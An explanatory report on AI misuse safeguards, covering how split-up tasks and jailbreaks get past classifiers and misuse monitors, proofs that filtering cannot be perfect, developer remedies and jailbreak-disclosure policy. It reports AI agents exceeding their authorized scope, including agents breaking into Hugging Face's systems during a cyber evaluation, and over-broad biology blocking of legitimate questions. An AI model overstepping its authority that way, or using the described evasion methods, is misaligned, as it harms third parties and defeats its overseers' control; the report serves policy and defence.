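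The questions were multiple-choice, so an attacker could get some right by guessing. The researchers also treated an answer as correct if several strong models agreed on it, without having a biologist check it. But guessing cannot explain the gap between splitting a question and using an ordinary jailbreak, since an attacker could guess with either method.

Glukhov and colleagues point out that splitting a task only works if the user knows how the parts fit together. A novice who does not know what steps a project involves cannot divide it into steps, so splitting should help a trained biologist more. Brown's experiment partly undermines this, because a small model with little knowledge of the subject did the splitting. But the model split single questions, and planning months of laboratory work this way would be much harder. The novice could also make a mistake at each step.

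Account monitoring is the natural defense, and Brown and colleagues found it promising. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 versions of a monitor, a second system that checks conversations for misuse. They used about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks. In some, a user had split a harmful task into several requests, typically seven. The best monitors scored a transcript of this kind higher than a harmless one about 95 percent of the time.

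The monitors were much worse at raising the alarm at the right moment. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as timely only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the harmful goal. All the monitors did poorly by this measure when the user had split up the task. An early alarm interrupts someone who may have done nothing wrong, and a late one comes after the data has been stolen or the user has read the answer.

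The study also let monitors flag up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts. That limit is reasonable for comparing monitors in a laboratory, but across Hazel's 100 million conversations it would allow 10 million false alarms. Good results at that limit do not show how many split-up tasks a monitor would catch at a limit practical for a company.

### Whether jailbreaks ruin the answers

Some developers have hoped that jailbreaks would help defenders by confusing the model, as happened to Claude Opus 4 in an earlier Anthropic test.

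Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this hope more thoroughly in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bounty hunters and professional red teams, to five Claude models. They then compared each model's accuracy with and without the jailbreaks on five multiple-choice tests of harmless science questions. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, because an attacker would also look for whatever worked.

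When jailbroken, the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, when allowed to think for as long as possible, lost only 7.7 percent and still outscored a Sonnet 4.5 that had not been jailbroken on every test. An attacker may therefore get better answers from a jailbroken frontier model than from a weaker model that answers freely.

Accuracy fell more on work that required reasoning. Across all the models, it fell by 21.8 percent on the test that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0 percent on the one that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, it fell by 40 percent.

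Small losses can add up in the same way over a long project. Suppose an attacker needs ten correct answers in a row, and a jailbreak makes each one 7.7 percent less likely. The chance of getting all ten right falls to about 45 percent of what it would have been. That would be an obstacle for a novice who cannot spot a wrong answer, though an attacker can repeat questions and compare the replies.

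The jailbreak that reduced accuracy the least was an automated attack, which lowered the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2 percent. On 25 harmful biology requests, it got between 92 and 100 percent of the exchanges past Anthropic's deployed classifier, depending on the model. Most of the other 27 jailbreaks could not get past current classifiers, so their effect on accuracy matters less in practice.

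Zhu and colleagues studied only Claude models and assumed that accuracy on harmless questions would carry over to dangerous ones. They conclude that a developer should not rely on this loss of accuracy when arguing that a model is safe to release. That seems right, especially since the loss was smallest in the most capable model, which could also do the most harm.

### Testing without a proof

For certain image classifiers, mathematicians can prove that no sufficiently small change to a given picture will change the label. They can do this because a small change to a picture can be defined exactly. There is no such definition of "a request for help with a biological weapon", and Pramod and colleagues note that nobody can list every harmful aim in advance. Even with a perfect definition, no existing method could check a model with billions of weights against every text it might receive.

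Encryption, like AI safeguards, faces deliberate attackers, and its security rests on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in any reasonable time. People trust that assumption because experts have attacked it for decades and failed. A safeguard could earn trust in the same way, but as of December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it tested.

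### Whether the failure is permanent

Several researchers have tried to prove that filtering can never fully work. Their results are valid under their assumptions but depend heavily on them.

Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a certain way. Users can ask a model to write programs, so no filter can recognize every harmful one. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real machines, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical limit but is still worth installing.

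Their second result applies when a model can put its answers into any code the user specifies, and the filter sees only the answer and does not know the code. Any innocent-looking text could then be a coded version of a forbidden one, so a filter that had to stop forbidden content in every form would have to block everything. This assumes the model follows complicated instructions without errors, which is becoming more realistic. But the strict result does not cover a filter that reads the request together with the answer, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do.

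Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models no filter much faster than the model it protects can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a fixed amount of computation. A large model would have time to open a prompt sealed this way, but a fast filter would not.

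The assumption about speed is realistic, since developers want filters that use little compute, but the model itself is unrealistic. Ball and colleagues built it for the proof and admit that its behavior may be contrived. But they argue that flaws which once looked artificial have later caused real damage, such as the flaw that thieves used in 2016 to take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network.

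They also prove that filtering answers can be impossible, even for a filter with more computing power than the model. This result applies only when judging whether an answer is harmful is extremely difficult. A complex business plan with hidden effects might qualify. Clear instructions for producing a known virus probably would not, because an expert could recognize them. Both results apply to filters outside the model, so they do not rule out probes that read its internal activations.

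*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) examines a different defense, a program that rewrites dangerous prompts into safe ones before the model reads them. Suppose every prompt has a danger score and counts as safe below 0.5. The program leaves safe prompts unchanged, even one that scores 0.4999. If similar prompts must also get similar rewrites, the program has to leave a prompt that scores exactly 0.5 unchanged too, so the model receives a prompt that doesn't count as safe.

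A rewriting program therefore cannot simultaneously leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every prompt safe. A prompt exactly on the border between safe and unsafe may do little harm, but Bhatt and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, some clearly unsafe prompts also get through. The proof does not cover classifiers that refuse requests, filters on answers, safety training or human review, the main defenses developers use against biological misuse.

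None of these proofs shows how often a safeguard would fail or how much effort an attack would take. Glukhov and colleagues show, for example, that a system with only two permitted answers could in theory leak any text one bit at a time. A document of 6,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 48,000 exchanges. Hardly anyone would get the document, and a company that monitored user accounts would very likely notice the attempt.

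A filter is adequate if so few people can get past it, or they gain so little by doing so, that the remaining risk is acceptable. No theorem rules out such a filter. An open-ended model that strangers can use will probably always give some of them a forbidden answer, but the number who succeed and the effort it takes can still change a great deal.

### Making attacks too expensive for most people

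The case for optimism is that developers can combine safeguards. If three safeguards each stop 90 percent of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three, but if one technique defeats them all, as many as one in ten may get through. Developers therefore gain most from combining safeguards that miss different attacks, such as classifiers and probes.

Tracking alarms across an account's history makes it much easier to tell attackers from the general public, but not from the scientists whose work most resembles theirs. An ordinary user who has 100 conversations with Hazel has less than a one in ten million chance of setting off five false alarms, while an attacker who keeps trying will soon set off many more. But at a false alarm rate of 16 percent, an honest virologist would set off about 16 in 100 conversations.

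Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, formerly a pessimist, now thinks developers can contain the risk of terrible misuse if they release models carefully, according to The Cognitive Revolution. His reasons include the strength of OpenAI's and Anthropic's current safeguards, models that reason before they answer, monitoring of that reasoning, and several ways of monitoring a model's internal states. FAR.AI's leaderboard supports his view, at least for attackers who rely on known techniques.

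Making safeguards harder to circumvent deters some users more than others. A lone novice may give up after a week of refusals, while a government has the resources to continue. Once a working technique becomes public, circumvention no longer takes much effort for anyone.

An attacker can also choose a different model, as some of the scientists Anthropic caught did. Gemini and Grok remain easy to jailbreak for most kinds of misuse other than biology, and The Cognitive Revolution predicts damaging attacks if current trends continue. One company's excellent safeguards therefore protect the public only as long as no equally capable model is easier to jailbreak.

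## What a developer can do when a model fails

A developer whose model fails a test can repair the model, restrict it or keep it off the market. The sensible choice depends on how the model failed. In June 2026 Anthropic and the American government disagreed about what to do with Claude Fable 5, largely because they disagreed about how serious its failure was.

### How models fail

Alder was capable of helping with a biological weapon, but its safeguards held, so the developer has nothing to repair. The developer still has to keep the safeguards working after release and decide whether anyone may use the model without them.

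Cedar's safeguards failed within an hour, but its developer learned this before release and can still fix them in private. Dogwood's testers found a second jailbreak too late for another fix, so its developer has to release the model with a known vulnerability, release only part of it, or delay the release.

If someone finds a jailbreak after release, the developer has to fix it before many other people learn of it. That is possible with a hosted model, but if the weights are public, a fix doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

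A model can also fail without an attacker, by doing things nobody asked it to do. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Safeguards against malicious users do little about such failures of alignment, in which a model does not do what its developer and users intend.

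### Patching a jailbreak

The mildest remedy is to block the attack that worked and test again. Anthropic did this with Fable 5. It had released the model to the public on June 9, 2026, and had given a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. The export controls followed on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its concern in any detail.

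Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

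The Amazon researchers had therefore found a real way around the safeguards, but on this evidence it gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from weaker models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the American government's testing center, examined the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

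Anthropic fixed the problem by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Users got Fable 5 back on July 1 after 19 days without it, though some of that time went into talks with the government. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The 99 percent figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker who changes the technique enough may still get through. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The developer can learn whether a patch blocks the whole class only by having attackers try variations, so a retest that only repeats the original attack is of little use.

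### Blocking more than necessary

A developer that cannot yet tell exactly which requests are dangerous can block a wider range of them. Anthropic designs its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers usually gets answers only to requests in this margin, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. It ranks minor jailbreaks below narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behavior, and below universal ones. At the end of June, Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 minor.

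The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and the company did not yet have a classifier precise enough to let harmless questions through. Waiting for one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

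In the meantime, people who asked Fable 5 about their symptoms or a blood test got answers from a less capable model. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI cofounder who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions then triggered the switch to a weaker model about 85 percent less often. Patients, students and doctors benefited most. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for their research.

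Sending a blocked request to a weaker model annoys users less than refusing it, but is only as safe as the weaker model. The researcher who asked Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals used only weaker models. Blocking a wide margin of harmless requests around the dangerous ones also does not help against a universal jailbreak, which gets an attacker past the blocks on both.

### Removing a function

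A developer can also release a model but withhold its most dangerous function from most users. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity on September 1, 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

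OpenAI warned that the safeguards on the public version of Astra might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review a flagged action before the model continues. For companies that connect their own software to Astra, the task stops. This could cost a company money if the job has been running for ten hours, whereas losing an answer in a conversation is a small annoyance.

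Sometimes a developer can allow the safer part of a function and block the rest. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the September version of the model may look for software vulnerabilities but not write programs that exploit them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards. Part of the reduction comes from allowing work that Anthropic had forbidden, so the figure overstates how much better the classifier became at telling attackers from defenders.

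A developer can switch off a tool such as web search, or a connection to laboratory equipment, almost at once. Removing knowledge is slower because the developer has to retrain and retest the model, and the removal may not last. As with filtered training data, users may be able to supply the missing facts themselves or, if they have the weights, train the facts back in.

### Trusted access for vetted users

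Trusted access can help where classifiers cannot, because it depends on who is asking as well as what they ask. Hazel's classifier wrongly flagged 80,000 conversations about advanced biology. If the developer vetted the scientists who had half of these conversations, it could stop refusing them without giving unvetted users any more access.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anybody can use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 is available only through two verification programs. One is for cybersecurity, and the other lets life scientists use the model for professional research and development, with looser biology safeguards but all the others unchanged. Anthropic enrolled the first scientists in partnership with the American government. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only American organizations could use it.

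The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced in October that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the new British lab trusted access to their models, as part of contributions worth up to £200 million. Google DeepMind said only that it "will look to" provide access. The lab will work on detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines and treatments, the kind of research that broad biology classifiers obstruct.

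Vetting takes time and favors people at well-known institutions. A large pharmaceutical company can pay someone to fill in the forms, but a doctoral student at a small university, or a scientist in a country without an agreement, may have to use the weaker model.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI companies can build on pharmaceutical companies' existing rules for handling dangerous biological material, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Those rules are a good start, but an employee can copy a model's answer into an email, which makes it harder to control than vials of a virus that a company can lock in a freezer and count. Trusted users are also mostly experts, who can do more with a dangerous answer than a novice. Knowing who employs a user is not enough to decide whether to trust them, as Anthropic found with the supposed civilians who planned to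 work at a military institute.

Developers can watch for trusted users who abuse that trust, but businesses dislike having a supplier store their conversations. Anthropic required conversations with Fable 5 to be stored for 30 days, partly so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and customers objected. Under a new system for businesses, the records will stay in the customer's cloud storage, and by default the customer will do any human review. A customer that was misusing the model would then be reviewing its own conduct, so the automated checks would have to catch the misuse. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no records kept, which weakens a protection Anthropic had emphasized in June.

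### Releasing in stages, later or not at all

In a staged release, the developer starts with a few users or functions and adds more as it gains confidence. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 this way after the export controls, beginning with a set of American organizations. It released Fable 5 to everyone at once but withheld the model's help with most of biology, so in effect it staged the release by subject.

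Releasing the model to a small group first limits the damage if something goes wrong. The developer also learns quickly which legitimate requests its safeguards block, but it learns much less about attacks, because carefully chosen customers rarely try to get around the safeguards. A first month without incidents among 100 trusted companies is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when millions of strangers get access.

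Delaying a release gives the developer time for other repairs but fixes nothing by itself. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model 27 days later. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger encryption of the weights and more monitoring while developing Astra. OpenAI itself decided when the work was sufficient, and customers only had to wait a few weeks for a new model.

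Delay is most valuable before a developer publishes weights. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes a July 12 post in which chief executive Sam Altman said the company needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

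Withholding a model altogether is the surest way to keep users from misusing it. It may also be the only adequate remedy for a fault like GPT-6.1 Astra's until the developer has retrained the model. Trusted access would not help, because a vetted hospital or bank can answer for its employees but not for a model that exceeds its instructions. A classifier that screens users' requests would not help much either, because the requests may be harmless.

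But a model can do harm before anyone releases it. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the models involved was unreleased and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, then paused new model training for two weeks to improve its monitoring and isolate its tests. A company that withholds a model but keeps using it internally needs these protections as much as it would after a release.

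### Switching off a model that people use

Suspending a hosted model stops every attack on it at once, but also stops all legitimate use. Anthropic received the order on Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and cut off all customers to comply. The law firm Steptoe concluded that businesses should not let anything critical depend on a single model.

Anthropic warned that nearly all new releases would stop if the government recalled every company's models over narrow jailbreaks. The objection is strong because testers have found a way around almost every safeguard they have studied. It would be weaker if someone had published a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, because a novice could use it within minutes, while the developer might need days to train a better classifier.

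Even then, the developer might not need to suspend the whole model. Fable 5 already sent blocked requests to another model, so Anthropic could probably have sent all security or all biology questions there while it worked on a repair. This would not have satisfied the government in June, because the order excluded people by nationality and not by what they asked. A suspension also does not take back what users have already learned, and attackers can switch to a competitor's model.

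### Faults in published weights

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23 the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that the model's safeguards failed to stop it from helping with offensive hacking. Moonshot published the weights anyway, and people who run their own copies lack even the protections of its hosted service.

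Moonshot had four days to act on the published findings before releasing the weights. It could have postponed them, as OpenAI did with its own in 2025. Now it can only improve its hosted version and train a successor, which may not be safer. *Security Stress Test* found, for example, that DeepSeek released two models in a row with the same weakness. The remaining protections lie outside AI companies, such as in biology, where firms that make DNA to order can check what customers request.

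### What developers promise to do

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI began slowing the work when it could not rule out the Critical level, more than three weeks before it decided that Astra had reached it. The framework can therefore slow development even when a test is inconclusive, though OpenAI interprets the results.

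Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

The change is defensible if a pause by one company would only let an equally capable and less careful rival get ahead. But the promise then lapses when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to release a model too soon. Two companies can also judge the same situation differently. OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

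After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic made more specific promises about jailbreaks. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing. For the most severe jailbreaks, it will begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It did not set a deadline for completing a fix. California's law makes such promises binding if they are part of the company's published framework.

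### How outsiders report a jailbreak

A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about, and many of the people who find jailbreaks work outside the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks to developers, describe a system that discourages such reports.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher must first be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement, which forbids discussing the findings without the company's consent. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed. If the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model, it may be unclear whether the researcher is allowed to warn that competitor. The company also grades submissions by standards the researcher cannot see, and it has a reason to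 grade them low because it likes to advertise that its models withstood outside attacks.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they have. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which let users complain about an answer but not explain how they got it. The companies may exclude jailbreaks partly because they fear lawsuits, since a record of a reported danger could later help a victim prove negligence.

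Developers vary widely in how quickly they fix failures. Anthropic fixed the Fable 5 bypass in less than three weeks, while its best models were offline and the government was waiting. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it produced clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a different jailbreak, which researchers at the security company Mindgard used on SpaceXAI's Grok. That jailbreak still worked the weekend before the article appeared in July 2026.

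Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks, launched after the suspension, shows that secrecy agreements are not essential. Anyone can submit a finding about Fable 5 without signing one, tell other affected companies, and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for findings, and the channel does not cover biology, where a jailbreak could do more harm.

Developers also need to decide which reports to deal with first. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic proposed in June to score each jailbreak on four questions:

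- How much does it let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow?
- How many different dangerous tasks does it work for?
- How little skill and effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can someone obtain it?

The Amazon finding would score low on the first two questions, because weaker models could do the same work and the technique was narrow. But it probably took little skill, since Anthropic describes it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A universal jailbreak for biology that took an expert 30 hours to develop would have nearly the opposite scores. If someone then posted it online, its scores on the last two questions would rise sharply and immediately, and a developer that had postponed the repair because the total score was moderate would have made a serious mistake.

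Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading standards, accept reports all year and let researchers describe their work in general terms after the model is fixed. They also want researchers to be free to warn governments and other affected companies. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer at once. Researchers would keep their findings private for a limited time, then get public credit and a payment. The clearinghouse would publish how long each company took to fix its models.

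Computer security has worked in a similar way since 1988 through CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the center. CERT/CC has already handled at least one jailbreak report, which concerned DeepSeek. The company replied that it considered the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protection. A coordinator can get a company to answer in public, but it cannot make the company agree that the problem is serious or fix it by a certain date. An AI clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need excellent security.

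### Choosing a remedy

For each failure, the table gives the mildest remedy likely to be enough. The stronger remedy is for cases where the mild one does not work or takes too long.

| Failure | Mildest adequate remedy | Stronger remedy | Cost to legitimate users | How it can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability, adequate safeguards | Release with safeguards; trusted access to the riskiest functions | Staged release | Vetting, and some false refusals | Someone later gets past the safeguards, or a trusted user misuses the model |
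| Safeguards broken before release | Patch the jailbreak and retest with variations | Block the whole subject, or delay | More false refusals, or a wait | The patch leaves similar attacks open |
| Fault that cannot be repaired in time | Remove the function or send its requests to a weaker model | Delay or withhold the model | Loss of the function, or of the model | The weaker model may also give dangerous help |
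| Jailbreak found after release | Tighten the classifiers, first for the most severe jailbreaks | Suspend the function, then the model | Interrupted work | Attackers use it before the repair, or move to another model |
| Fault in published weights | Warn the public and repair the next version | None that reaches existing copies | Little | People keep using the old copies |
| Model exceeds its authority | Retrain it, limit its tools and monitor its actions | Withhold or deactivate it | A wait, or loss of the model | It does harm inside the company or during tests |

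## Whether release should depend on tests that no model fully passes

Patches, restrictions and delays make a model harder to misuse, but only withholding it rules out misuse. A law that lets developers release only models that pass its tests has to set a standard for passing. If the standard is that no jailbreak exists, developers could not release any capable model, judging by the UK AI Security Institute's record. Under any weaker standard, someone has to decide how much circumvention is tolerable.

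For now, each developer decides whether its test results are good enough to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), an industry group's survey of developers' safety frameworks, notes that their thresholds for acceptable risk vary. Two companies could therefore get the same test results and make opposite decisions. The senators negotiating a duty of care in September 2026 discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), it was unclear what would count as reasonable.

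### Three ways to define a pass

A law could allow a model's release only if nobody knows of a working universal jailbreak when testing ends. The rule is easy to understand and gives the developer a strong reason to fix whatever the testers find. But it rewards a poor search, since a small or unskilled red team finds fewer jailbreaks and passes more models.

A law could instead set a minimum number of hours of expert work, or of dollars, that it must take to break a model's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI already measure resistance in these units. A model could pass even if testers had found a jailbreak, as long as finding it took enough time or money. But later attackers can reuse a published jailbreak with almost no effort or money, so the law would also have to require developers to fix public jailbreaks quickly.

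The remaining option is to compare a model's expected harm with its expected benefit, as the FRONTIER Act does when it defines acceptable mitigation. This option comes closest to what the public cares about, because a jailbreak that produces useless answers matters less than one that helps someone build a weapon. But this comparison requires probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

Suppose a hosted model called Juniper could give novices real help with a biological weapon if it had no safeguards. Expert testers find a universal jailbreak after 150 hours, above the legal minimum of 100. Analysts estimate that releasing Juniper in full would save 60 lives a year through better medicine, but would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by one in 1,000, which adds an average of 100 deaths a year. If only vetted users could get help with advanced biology, Juniper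 would save 50 lives a year and raise the chance of an attack by one in 50,000, which adds an average of two deaths a year.

| Rule | Decision on Juniper | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No known universal jailbreak | Do not release it yet | The testers know one that works |
| Attack must cost at least 100 expert hours | Release it | The jailbreak took 150 hours to find |
| Expected benefit must exceed expected harm | Release it, but limit advanced biology to vetted users | 60 lives saved against 100 lost in full release; 50 against 2 with the limit |

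The developer then patches the jailbreak overnight. Juniper passes the no-known-jailbreak rule the next morning, although the experts could probably find another jailbreak in a few weeks. The comparison of harm and benefit has a different weakness, because its result depends on very small probabilities. If full release raised the chance of an attack by one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, it would cause an average of ten deaths a year and would be acceptable. No red team can tell which probability is right, because that depends on how many people want to carry out an attack and how many of them the police would catch.

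The most practical rule for a regulator is probably a minimum number of hours that experts must need to circumvent the safeguards. Developers can know the minimum before they start, and testers can check whether a model meets it, although different teams will take different times. At $200 an hour, 100 hours of expert work costs $20,000, which might stop a lone novice but not a government. Whether the law should require 100 hours or 1,000 still depends on how much harm and how much good the model could do. Legislators or regulators could weigh these once for each level of capability, so that testers would not have to guess the probability of an epidemic in every review.

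### The case for a binding condition

A developer earns money from the day it releases a model. If the model helps somebody make a weapon, most of the victims will have had no say in the release and may never have used the product. Even a careful company has to worry about losing customers to a competitor that tests less. A rule that binds all developers removes some of that pressure.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, points out that a company can walk away from voluntary tests at any time. He wants the government to require an independent answer to the question "Is this model safe to release?" and to block the release of any model that fails.

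Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act with Representative Mike Lawler, also rejects voluntary testing. He told an audience in November that it was very important to "make sure we're actually looking at these models before they're deployed", MeriTalk reports. When Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced their own bill, Blumenthal said AI companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

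Twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and FAR.AI, made a similar argument in a letter to the Senate on September 16, 2026. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) signed and published, they asked for compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government. They called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, but did not say what should happen to a model that does badly.

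A binding condition could also restrain officials. Sexton thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had capabilities similar to Claude Fable 5's, and asks whether the administration would have issued a similar order if someone had called about a GPT-5.5 jailbreak. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a fair review needs published thresholds, fixed time limits, understandable outcomes and accountability. Without these, De Mooy says, a review depends on relationships and often on politics.

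### Time to prepare

The UK AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards will not prevent all misuse, but argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can still delay the point at which malicious uses become cheap and widely accessible. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of or anticipate a capability and when malicious people can use it in practice. During that time, governments can strengthen their rules and society can become more resilient.

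Suppose government testers discover on March 1 that Juniper can help with a dangerous procedure. The developer releases it on March 31 with safeguards that stop nearly everyone, and a foreign company publishes the weights of an equally capable model on September 1. Defenders would have six months to prepare, during which companies that make DNA to order could improve their checks on customers. If Juniper had weak safeguards, defenders would have one month. If nobody tested it before release, they might learn of the danger only when the public did.

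The buffer is useful only if somebody uses it, and a government that keeps its test results secret may leave hospitals and DNA companies unprepared. The government could instead warn the people who need to act without publishing details that would help an attacker.

### Where the administration, Congress and the developers stand

President Trump prefers voluntary reviews. He called off the signing of an earlier version of his June order because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News. On September 14 he asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The same day, Reuters reports, he said existing powers were sufficient. Those powers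 include June's export controls.

Senator Ted Cruz's position is less clear. He took part in the September talks on a Senate bill. In November he hoped that the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to Boston 25 News' *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. That hope does not commit him to any test or to any consequence for failing one.

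MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, for federal standards and independent audits to verify that developers meet them before releasing a model.

The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, accept government testing but disagree about what should happen when a model fails. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, but under OpenAI's earlier proposal the federal testing center could not block a release. Anthropic would let the government block one if a court agreed. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases and that it accepts this. It still sets those requirements itself and decides when a model has met them.

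### How far the comparison with medicine and nuclear power goes

Sexton compares AI models with cars, medicines and nuclear energy, which the government checks before they reach the public. The comparison shows that such checks are normal. It also suggests that a model need not be perfect to pass, since regulators approve medicines with serious side effects if the benefits are large enough.

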